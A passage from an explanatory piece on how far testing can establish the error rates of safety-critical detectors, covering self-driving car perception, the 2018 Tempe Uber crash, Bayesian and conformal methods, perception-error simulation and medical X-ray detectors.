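At 100 decisions an hour, the 545 million targets needed for Lala's limit would take about 5.4 million hours of driving, or six years for a hundred cars driving day and night. Counting decisions differently doesn't shorten the test. If only one decision in ten involves a person, the limit per person is ten times looser, but the car also takes ten times as long to meet each person. The driving time is always about 3h/T, where h is the probability that a miss kills someone and T is the tolerable number of deaths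 per hour. Evidence that most misses aren't fatal would shorten the test, since about 54,000 hours would be enough if only one miss in 100 killed someone.

Testing on stored pictures is faster, but somebody has to collect and label them. At ten seconds a picture, labelling 545 million would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 working years.

False-alarm rates are often easier to establish, because most of a detector's input contains no target. The earlier example allowed one needless hard stop in 10,000 hours. Testing a hundred cars could show that they meet this limit in less than two weeks, if none of them made such a stop.

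### The arguments of 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before they considered learned detectors for driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight may have to be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for a failure.

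Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined ways to avoid the wait. One was to find and fix bugs, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

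Developers might also have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers can't confirm that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if the failures were independent. A tester could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

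When a camera and a radar serve as independent checks, a tester can measure with moderate effort how often each one misses people. But showing that they rarely miss the same person takes about as much testing as if the pair were a single detector.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system makes decisions rarely and testers can test each one quickly, they can cover centuries of operation in a feasible test. A system that decides once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test per decision would need only 1.3 years. Many medical detectors fit this description, since a computer can analyse a year of a hospital's X-rays in a short time. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must establish whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the program.

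Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another ten without failure is 99%, but the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. Before an observer can give a system an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, they must first watch it do so for a billion hours.

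Both arguments depend only on whether the software's answers are right or wrong, not on how it works, so they apply equally to learned detectors. Some of the other evidence that engineers use is weaker for these detectors. Littlewood and Strigini give the examples of a simple design and a new design that changes as little as possible from a trusted one. A large neural network isn't simple, and retraining can change its answers in ways that are hard to predict. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that any repair may introduce a new fault, which only another long period without failures can rule out.

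### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for automated cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years. By the formula for one miss, a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

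Measuring the death rate takes longer still. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles of driving. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres of testing for motorway driving alone. These figures differ mainly because they are based on different standards of proof and different benchmarks, but all are far more than a company could drive before selling its first car.

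Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is narrower than people sometimes assume. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. Large fleets can also eventually drive the 275 million miles needed for deaths. Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles, a fifth of that total, by January 2025, but it did so with taxis already in service. Evidence gathered in service can justify extending a car's authority, but it can't justify putting the car into service in the first place.

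According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and colleagues, a car's test mileage also supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Statistical models of how reliability improves can carry over some confidence from earlier versions, but each new version still needs some road testing.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a detector before its final test, from earlier trials and from how carefully its developers worked. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The engineer states a prior, which gives the probability of each possible miss rate before the test, and then shifts probability towards the rates that fit the results best.

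The prior is difficult to choose. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that even two standard priors for someone with little knowledge differ, because one puts more weight near zero than the other. A developer could therefore choose a prior that makes the detector look safer. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the engineer states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer consistent with those beliefs.

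Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a detector's miss rate is no more than 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is a hundred times better than Lala's limit. The most pessimistic prior puts this 90% exactly at 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. It puts the other 10% just above the limit, since a detector that is only slightly too bad is the hardest to expose. Write a for the prior confidence, g for the good miss rate and b for the limit. After n targets without a miss, the probability that the detector meets the limit is at least

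a(1 − g)ⁿ / [a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The table shows how many targets it takes to raise this probability to 95%.

| Confidence before the test | Targets without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 541 million |
| 90% | 137 million |
| 94% | 35 million |
| 95% | none |

An engineer who starts out 90% confident needs only a quarter of the original 545 million targets, but already had most of the final confidence before the test began. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) introduced a variant of the method for automated cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They present it as useful where the design already gives strong reasons to expect safety. Bloomfield and colleagues also think it could make the required testing feasible, on the same condition.

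It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in such a low miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini consider relying on the development method's past record. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would give 90%. But someone would have to know that all eight earlier detectors had miss rates below 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and no test could have shown that either.

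A strong prior can also increase the amount of testing needed. A miss is a hundred times more likely from a detector at the limit than from one with the good miss rate. If the detector misses one target, the engineer who started at 90% would need at least 980 million targets by the same formula, more than the 863 million that the ordinary bound requires after one miss.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an even more severe case, which can arise when the engineer treats misses and false alarms separately. Suppose the engineer has a belief about only the total error rate. A pessimist can then assume that good detectors make false alarms but never miss, so a single miss proves that this detector isn't good, and no number of later successes restores the lost confidence. If the engineer's records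 don't show which kind of error occurred, confidence can recover after a finite number of successes under the same calculation. Poorer records therefore lead to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the engineer was conservative throughout. To avoid a permanent loss of confidence after one error, the engineer needs evidence that even good detectors sometimes make each kind of error.

### Harder cases and simulated ones

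Most miles of driving are uneventful, so testers can save time by concentrating on dangerous conditions. They measure the miss rate separately in each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of targets in the condition × miss rate in the condition).

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in fog at night. If a detector finds 3,000 such pedestrians without a miss, its miss rate in those conditions is below 0.1%, so they add less than one miss per million pedestrians overall. An ordinary test would need about three million pedestrians to include that many in fog at night.

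Weighted testing no longer reduces the number of pedestrians needed if the tester also has to show that the detector almost never errs in ordinary conditions. Those conditions contain 99.9% of the pedestrians, so showing an overall rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ would still take more than 500 million pedestrians. Weighted testing works well when testers have good reason to believe that nearly all errors happen in the conditions they chose. It is weakest against failures that nobody thought to look for. Salako and Muhammad add that such methods usually need validated models of how often the dangerous scenarios arise.

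Testers can run a detector on half a billion simulated pedestrians, and nobody has to label them because the program placed them there. But a perfect score only establishes a low miss rate on simulated pedestrians. Suppose one real pedestrian in a million looks like nothing the simulator can produce, perhaps because of an unusual costume or a reflection, and the detector misses all of them. Its real miss rate is then at least one in a million, about 180 times Lala's limit. To rule this out, testers would have to compare the simulator with a vast number of real encounters. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving that they are extremely rare.

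### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

The methods so far measure how well the detector performs at a given operating threshold. Conformal risk control instead starts from the error rate that people will accept and uses test cases, called calibration data, to choose a threshold that keeps the expected error at or below that rate.

For misses, the rule is simple. Take n cases that contain a target, and let k be the number that the detector would miss at a given threshold. Then choose the highest threshold for which

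(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the accepted miss rate.

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next case, whose score nobody has seen yet, as a miss.

Suppose a hospital accepts a miss rate of 10% and has 19 X-rays with a tumour. Adding one to both the number of misses and the number of X-rays gives 2/20, or 10%, for one miss and 3/20, or 15%, for two. The detector may therefore miss one of the 19. If the lowest scores are 22, 31 and 38, the hospital can set the threshold at 30, so that the detector misses only the tumour that scored 22.

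This works because a new tumour's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20 scores, if the tumour comes from the same mix of patients and no scores are tied. The detector misses the new tumour only if its score is below 31, which means it ranks lowest or second lowest, and the probability of that is 2/20. The argument doesn't require the scores to be accurate probabilities, or any knowledge of how the detector works.

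The guarantee is an average over cases like the calibration data and over the different calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. With only 19 tumours, the threshold depends heavily on chance. About 42% of such sets would lead to a true miss rate above 10%, and 8% would lead to one above 20%. Lower rates from other sets offset these in the average. A confidence bound is stricter because it requires that few sets lead to a rate above the limit. Meeting a 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 tumours without a miss.

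The car detector that missed 25% of pedestrians in fog could still satisfy a guarantee that it misses no more than 1% on average. The hospital's guarantee would also no longer hold if the hospital bought a new scanner or began to see different patients, because new tumours would no longer be equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking.

Conformal risk control still requires a lot of data when the accepted miss rate is very low. Even with no misses in the calibration data, an accepted rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ would require about 182 million targets. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the rule makes the detector report a target every time. Controlling misses this way doesn't limit false alarms, so a hospital has to check separately whether the resulting threshold is useful.

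### How a test flatters a detector

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent, correctly labelled and typical of real use. Tests often violate each assumption in a way that makes the detector look better than it is.

Video is the clearest example of cases that aren't independent. A camera that films 1,000 pedestrians for ten seconds each, at 30 frames a second, produces 300,000 frames. If the detector never misses and the tester counts every frame as a separate case, the bound on the miss rate is 0.001%. If the tester counts people, it is 0.3%, or 300 times higher. The truth may be in between, because successive frames differ a little. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

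N / [1 + (f − 1) × ρ],

where N is the number of frames, f the number of frames per person and ρ the correlation between frames of the same person. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 300,000 frames to about 9,700 effective cases. People filmed on the same street on the same evening aren't fully independent of one another either, so counting people may still be too generous.

Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor are at best approximately independent. The conservative Bayesian method in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes a separate probability that one failure follows another, so an engineer can examine how much a claim relies on independence.

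As with the radiologists' reports, the test doesn't count a miss when the labellers overlook the same target as the detector. If both overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the true miss rate is at least 0.1%, however long the test runs without recording a miss. A tester who wants to demonstrate a miss rate of one in a million therefore needs labels more reliable than that, or at least labels whose errors are unrelated to the detector's.

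Once a detector can act, its actions may hide whether its detections were correct. If a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that testers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation, and that the result depends on the simulator's assumptions. Their calculations assume that the labels are correct.

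Finally, the mix of test cases may be easier than the mix in real use. The stop-sign detector described earlier missed 3.3% of signs in ordinary pictures and 32.6% in artificial snow. If 1% of the signs in a test appeared in snow, its overall miss rate would be 3.6%. In a place where 20% of signs appear in snow, it would be 9.2%. Adding more pictures with the same mix to the test would make the 3.6% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 9.2%.

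Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check whether a safety result carries over to a new environment. They use recorded runs to estimate a range for each of the vision system's error probabilities, and calculate the highest chance of an unsafe outcome within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that its error probabilities fall within the same ranges. The result combines two probabilities, for example a 90% chance that the system is safe in at least 99% of runs. If the new environment is very different, the first probability drops, so the engineer can see that the old guarantee may not hold there. Peper and colleagues demonstrate the method only on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill. It also requires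 data from the new environment, so it can't be used for conditions that nobody has yet recorded.

### What testing alone can establish

Testing can establish a miss rate of about 1% with 300 independent, carefully labelled targets, and about 0.01% with 30,000. Tests of this size are enough for most of the limits that people propose for medical detectors, and for comparisons with radiologists, who miss several per cent of abnormalities or more. Some tests are still too small, like the study of defibrillators that included only 16 normal rhythms, but collecting more cases would solve that problem.

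Testing can show error rates between one in 10,000 and one in a million where targets are plentiful and the right answers are easy to establish. At these rates, labeling mistakes and differences between the test and real use are likely to matter more than the number of cases. Testing before use can't realistically establish a rate below about one in ten million for a detector that has to work in the open world.

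Lala's limit is in this last range, so anyone who accepts it has to rely on something besides a test of the detector. The earlier example combined a camera that misses one person in 10,000 with a radar that detects 999 of every 1,000 people the camera misses. Testing the camera takes about 30,000 people. Testing the radar takes about 3,000 people whom the camera missed, and finding them would take 30 million encounters. Engineers can avoid needing so many encounters only by arguing from physics or design that the two sensors fail for different reasons.

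## Whether a detector's error rates predict accidents

Even a test large enough to measure a detector's miss rate precisely may not settle how many accidents the detector will cause. Imagine two pedestrian detectors that each miss 5% of video frames. The first misses frames at random, so the chance that it misses a pedestrian ten frames in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³.

Suppose one detector misses each pedestrian in a random 5% of frames, while a second finds 95% of pedestrians in every frame and never finds the other 5%, perhaps because they are in wheelchairs. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians filmed for ten frames each, both detectors miss the pedestrian in about 500 of the 10,000 frames. The first almost certainly finds everybody at least once, while the second never finds 50 of them.

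Most real detectors are probably somewhere in between, with misses that come in runs. Let r be the probability that a detector misses a frame if it missed the one before. The chance that it misses ten frames in a row is then 0.05 × r⁹.

| Chance of a miss after a miss (r) | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (random misses) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 52 |
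| 100% (the same people every time) | 1 in 20 |

All four detectors have a miss rate of 5%. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that the usual detection scores ignore how detections in successive frames relate to each other, so all four could get the same score.

Persistent errors can cause a string of similar accidents. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 of its driverless cars because they could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. Such barriers are so rare that a detector could miss most of them and still have a low overall miss rate. The recall alone doesn't prove the detector was at fault, since planning software can also mishandle an object the detector has found.

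Whether a miss causes an accident also depends on when it happens. A car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 23 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose its detector misses a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and first reports her at 40 metres. At 30 frames a second, it has missed her in 43 frames, and the car still stops easily. If she instead steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead and the detector misses her for only 12 frames, the car hits her at about 24 kilometres an hour.

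Some misses don't matter. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) gives the example of a parked car far in the distance. Standard scores penalize missing it as much as missing a car that brakes hard just in front. A detector can also find an object but misjudge its speed or distance. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), some of these errors have the same effect as a miss, because the car treats a dangerous situation as safe.

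### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop.

The software then classified her "as an unknown object, as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle", according to the Board's preliminary report, quoted in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025). Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it did not predict that her steady walk would take her into the car's path.

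The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such situations because the company worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

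A test that checked only whether the detector had detected an object would have counted Herzberg as a success. Counting wrong classifications as errors would come closer to the problem. But a detector that consistently classified her as a bicycle would probably have been safer than one that was sometimes right but kept changing its classification, because the software would have kept track of her movement.

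*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) treats the crash as evidence that the car's decision-making couldn't cope with realistic perception errors. That seems right, but it isn't the whole explanation. The Board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and operator supervision among the contributing factors.

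### Fewer false alarms in exchange for slower braking

A simple calculation shows how much a delay can cost. Suppose a car is moving at speed v₀ and recognises a person at distance d. If it waits w seconds and then brakes at deceleration a, its speed v when it reaches the person is given by

v² = v₀² − 2a × (d − v₀ × w).

In this example, a vehicle is travelling at 18 metres per second (40 miles an hour) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A person is 21.6 metres ahead, which is 1.2 seconds away at that speed.

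| Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 10 mph |
| Half a second | 27 mph |
| One second | 37 mph |

These figures are not a reconstruction of the Tempe crash. Real brakes need a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the first figure is optimistic. But most people survive being hit at 10 miles an hour, while many die when hit at 37.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms it removes. In the earlier illustration, one needless hard stop in 1,000 injures someone. If a delay prevents 500 needless stops for every real emergency, it avoids half an injury on average but makes one collision much more violent. If it prevented 100,000, it would avoid 100 injuries and Uber's choice would look much more reasonable, but a car with that many false alarms probably shouldn't be on a public road.

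A much shorter delay is enough if false alarms occur randomly from frame to frame. If a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of frames, at 30 frames a second, and the car brakes only after five alarms in a row, random false alarms would stop it about once in 90,000 hours. That check takes less than 0.2 seconds. Waiting a full second helps only against false alarms that persist for many frames, and some of those will last longer than a second. The car could also have begun to slow gently while it checked.

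### Putting errors into a simulator

Researchers can use a simulator to test how a car responds to detection errors without endangering anyone. Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the sensors and detector of Baidu's Apollo software with a perception error model, which adds errors to the true positions of simulated objects before passing them to the planning software. In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. The researchers varied how much of the time the car detected the vehicle ahead and the average length of the gaps between detections, up to ten seconds.

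The results stopped improving once the car detected the other vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. The planning software can apparently handle a detector that misses a quarter of all frames if the gaps are short. The researchers chose these errors by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how long a real detector's gaps are.

Short gaps in detection can be dangerous at high speed. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated deliberate interference with a car's sensor that made the vehicle ahead temporarily disappear from the car's perception. On a highway, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on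 average. Uber's software lost Herzberg's tracking history in a similar way. In stop-and-go traffic, the car collided less often, but it came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. Because the interference was deliberate, these percentages don't show how often such gaps occur in ordinary driving.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, made the errors more realistic by learning them from data. They ran Apollo's detector on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into zones. For each zone and degree of obstruction, they estimated how likely the detector was to find an object, given whether it had found it a moment before, and how far off the reported position would be. They built one model for a front camera, one for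 lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together, and ran each 500 times in three situations. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the person or vehicle ahead, which they consider as serious as a collision.

| Situation | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Car follows a slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
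| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first situation, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, but it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planning software didn't foresee a collision. The researchers counted an object as detected if its reported position was within ten metres of the true one. A pedestrian in the car's path could therefore count as detected even if the model placed them far enough away to be in no danger. The detection rate didn't reveal this error partly because the matching rule was so loose. A stricter rule would have lowered the camera model's rate.

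The danger also depended on how the car drove. The combined situation was safer than the one with only a pedestrian, because the car drove more slowly behind another vehicle.

The model doesn't simulate false detections, so it can't show how often the car would brake for no reason. The nuScenes dataset also has object labels only twice a second, so it is poorly suited to studying anything as short as the 0.4-second gaps that caused highway collisions in the other study.

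### Scores that weigh errors by their consequences

Simulations take time, so some researchers have tried to build the consequences of an error into the detector's score. Philion and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where a car would go next, using recorded drives. They run it once with the true objects in the scene and once with the objects that the detector reports. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how different the two predictions are. If P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) the probability given the detected ones, the score at each future moment is the sum over all positions of

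P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)].

It is zero if the detections don't change the prediction. As a simplified example, suppose that with the true objects, the network gives a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping. A missed parked car might change these to 88% and 12%, for a score of 0.002. A false obstacle in the car's lane might reverse them, for a score of

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76.

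When the researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse if the vehicles were close or fast, while the conventional nuScenes score hardly changed. When they added errors throughout the scenes without regard to danger, both scores worsened together. Conventional scores therefore seem most misleading when errors fall mainly on important objects or mainly on unimportant ones.

Philion and colleagues also asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score. The researchers chose scenes on which the two scores disagreed, so this doesn't mean the nuScenes score is usually wrong. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the task, and their opinions aren't accident data.

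A more basic problem is that the score measures the change in the car's plan, not the harm it causes. Suppose the car should stop for a pedestrian with 90% probability, and a miss reduces this to 10%. The score is again 1.76, as it was for the false obstacle, although running someone over is usually much worse than a needless stop.

Volk and colleagues' safety metric, first presented in 2020, accounts for the severity of a collision. It starts with a score for detection quality, based on how many objects the detector misses or falsely reports and how accurately it outlines the rest. If the detector misses an object that the car could soon hit, the metric multiplies this score by a factor between 0.9, for a collision with almost no effect, and 0, for one that would probably kill someone. The score also drops if the detector takes more than 0.1 seconds to find an object that has come dangerously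 close, and falls to zero if it takes as long as the car needs to brake to a stop.

In one example scene, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist in the car's path, so its safety score was 0.

The researchers compared three detectors. Each cell of the table gives the mean average precision (the conventional score) and then the safety score. Higher is better for both.

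| Scenes | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded streets | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Simulated crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| Simulated country road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

On the recorded streets and at the crossing, the detector with the best average precision also has the best safety score. On the motorway and the country road, RRC ranks last by average precision but first by safety score. It found 4% of the objects on the motorway, compared with 23% for YOLOv3, but Volk and colleagues conclude that it found more of the objects the car might hit.

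It would be a mistake to choose RRC because of this reversal. All three motorway scores mean a high risk of fatality under the researchers' classification. RRC led by only 0.01 on the country road, where there were just two objects, one of them too far away to matter. The researchers chose the factors for different injuries themselves and never compared the scores with collisions. The relevance factor applies only to misses, so a false alarm right in front of the car counts no more than one far off to the side.

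### Evidence that ordinary scores work

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary scores match what happens when a car drives with the detector. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 versions. Each version drove the same 36 simulated routes in heavy traffic, with the same tracking and planning software. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect match.

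| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with near objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| nuScenes score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the planned path's end point | 0.653 |

Plain average precision accounts for about 82% of the variation in collisions (0.903²). Giving more weight to near objects raises this to 91%, which supports the idea that relevance matters. But the two scores based on the car's plan, which should have been the most relevant, did worst. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL itself, which might have done better.

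This is the best evidence here that a detector's error rates predict accidents, because it compares scores with collisions rather than with opinions or other scores. But the sample is only 16 detectors, so the correlation of 0.903 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.74 to 0.97, even without accounting for the fact that half the detectors are less-trained versions of the other half. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner.

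This result can be reconciled with the earlier ones. All 16 detectors used lidar and fed the same planner, so they may well have made similar kinds of errors, and the ones that made fewer errors had fewer crashes. Piazzoni and colleagues compared a camera with lidar, which make different kinds of errors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) fits this explanation. In its mathematical model of a braking car, accidents were visibly more likely when the chance of a perception failure was one in 1,000 than when it was one in 10,000, with the rest of the model unchanged.

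A developer choosing between two versions of a lidar detector can therefore learn a lot from average precision, which takes about four minutes to calculate, whereas the simulated drives took three days per detector. But a correlation only helps rank the detectors, and the best of the 16 could still crash far too often.

### Verifying the detector together with its controller

Peper and colleagues' method uses the measured range of a vision system's errors to guarantee a minimum success rate for the whole system. In their simulated task, an agent had to get within two units of a target, using noisy estimates of the target's position. When the errors were random and averaged zero, the agent succeeded in every run, but the method could only guarantee a success rate of at least 58%.

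They then added a constant offset to the estimates. The agent succeeded in about half the runs with an offset of 2.45 units, but in only 2.5% with an offset of 3 units. It could correct random errors as it moved because each new estimate was wrong in a different direction, whereas the constant error kept directing it toward the same wrong place.

The method detected that its guarantee no longer applied. Its confidence that the new errors lay within the original range was between 65% and 78% without an offset, and fell to zero in all ten environments when there was an offset. These were easy cases, however, because the researchers left out smaller offsets that they couldn't clearly classify. The confidence figure is also a median over all the agent's possible positions, so the errors might be outside the range in almost half of them.

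The guaranteed success rate is 58%, rather than the observed 100%, because the guarantee assumes the worst case. It also depends on how finely the researchers divide the space. Halving the width of their grid squares raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, with the same agent and the same errors. Finer grids need more computation, and even this two-dimensional task involved about 16,000 possible transitions. A car in traffic would have to account for the position and speed of everyone nearby. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up is the method's most obvious limitation, so for now engineers have to rely mainly on simulation and road tests for whole vehicles.

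### When a detector's own error rates are enough

Error rates are most informative when the detector makes one decision per case and little happens between that decision and its effect. ChestLink comes close to this because no tracking software or later frame can correct it if it wrongly reports an X-ray as normal. A hospital can therefore estimate how many patients are affected by multiplying the miss rate by the number of abnormal X-rays. The hospital still has to count critical misses separately, because the Danish comparison found that the same number of misses can cause different amounts of harm.

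Defibrillators are a less clear case, because they check the patient's rhythm again two minutes later. With a miss rate of 10%, two analyses leave 1% of patients in fibrillation without a shock if the misses are random, but 10% if the device misses the same patients each time. A regulator could find out which is happening by counting misses per patient as well as per analysis, and would only need to test the device.

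For an insulin pump, the timing of sensor errors matters as well as their rate. If the glucose sensor reads too high at one moment and too low at the next, many of the errors cancel out, but a sensor that reads 20% too high all night may lead the pump to give too much insulin for hours. Whether this is dangerous depends on the pump's limits and on how quickly the patient's blood sugar responds.

For cars and robots that work near people, only tests of the whole system can show whether the detector's remaining errors are acceptable. The detector's error rates are useful for rejecting bad detectors early and for comparing similar ones. Engineers should at least report the longest gaps in detection, the distance at which the detector first finds each person, and the errors in position, since these would have exposed most of the problems in the simulations. The track tests for automatic emergency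 braking do test the whole system, but they cover only a few situations.

Whole-system results don't transfer easily either, because they apply to one combination of detector, planner, speed and brakes. Engineers have to repeat at least some of the tests when any of these changes. For example, removing Uber's one-second delay could have greatly reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg without changing its detector's error rates.

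## How authority is extended and withdrawn in stages

Developers and regulators often let a detector do a little more at each stage, because tests done elsewhere can't fully show how it will perform in a new setting. A hospital that buys an X-ray detector may use the same software as the published studies, but its patients and scanners are different. Engineers repeat tests after changing a car's brakes or planning software for a similar reason, since the old results may no longer apply. The early stages expose few people to the detector's errors, and developers and regulators use what they learn to decide whether to go further.

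### Why a good result may not carry over

The review by Vasilev and colleagues includes an algorithm that researchers tested on two collections of hospital X-rays.

| Collection | Abnormal X-rays missed | False alarms on normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1 | 46 of 1,838 (2.5%) | 3,639 of 5,909 (62%) |
| CXR-14 | 29 of 577 (5.0%) | 68 of 233 (29%) |

A hospital with patients like those in CXR-14 would have had twice as many misses as the DS-1 result suggested. Raising the threshold would also produce more misses and fewer false alarms, so the detector may have given the CXR-14 X-rays lower scores. In that case, the hospital could correct much of the problem by choosing its own threshold. Doctors may also have labelled the two collections differently.

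Sometimes a new threshold isn't enough. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from some American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at the new hospitals. They could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a network can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, which is useless or misleading elsewhere.

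Performance can also change over time. Lawrence Tallon, head of Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift" (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). Software that stays fixed between updates doesn't learn from new patients, but its error rates can still drift if the hospital replaces a scanner or family doctors start referring healthier people.

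BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process* describes the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers and hospitals test AI devices under close supervision. After seven case studies, the programme concluded in June 2026 that controlled tests alone don't adequately show how devices perform in real use.

### From stored X-rays to unchecked reports

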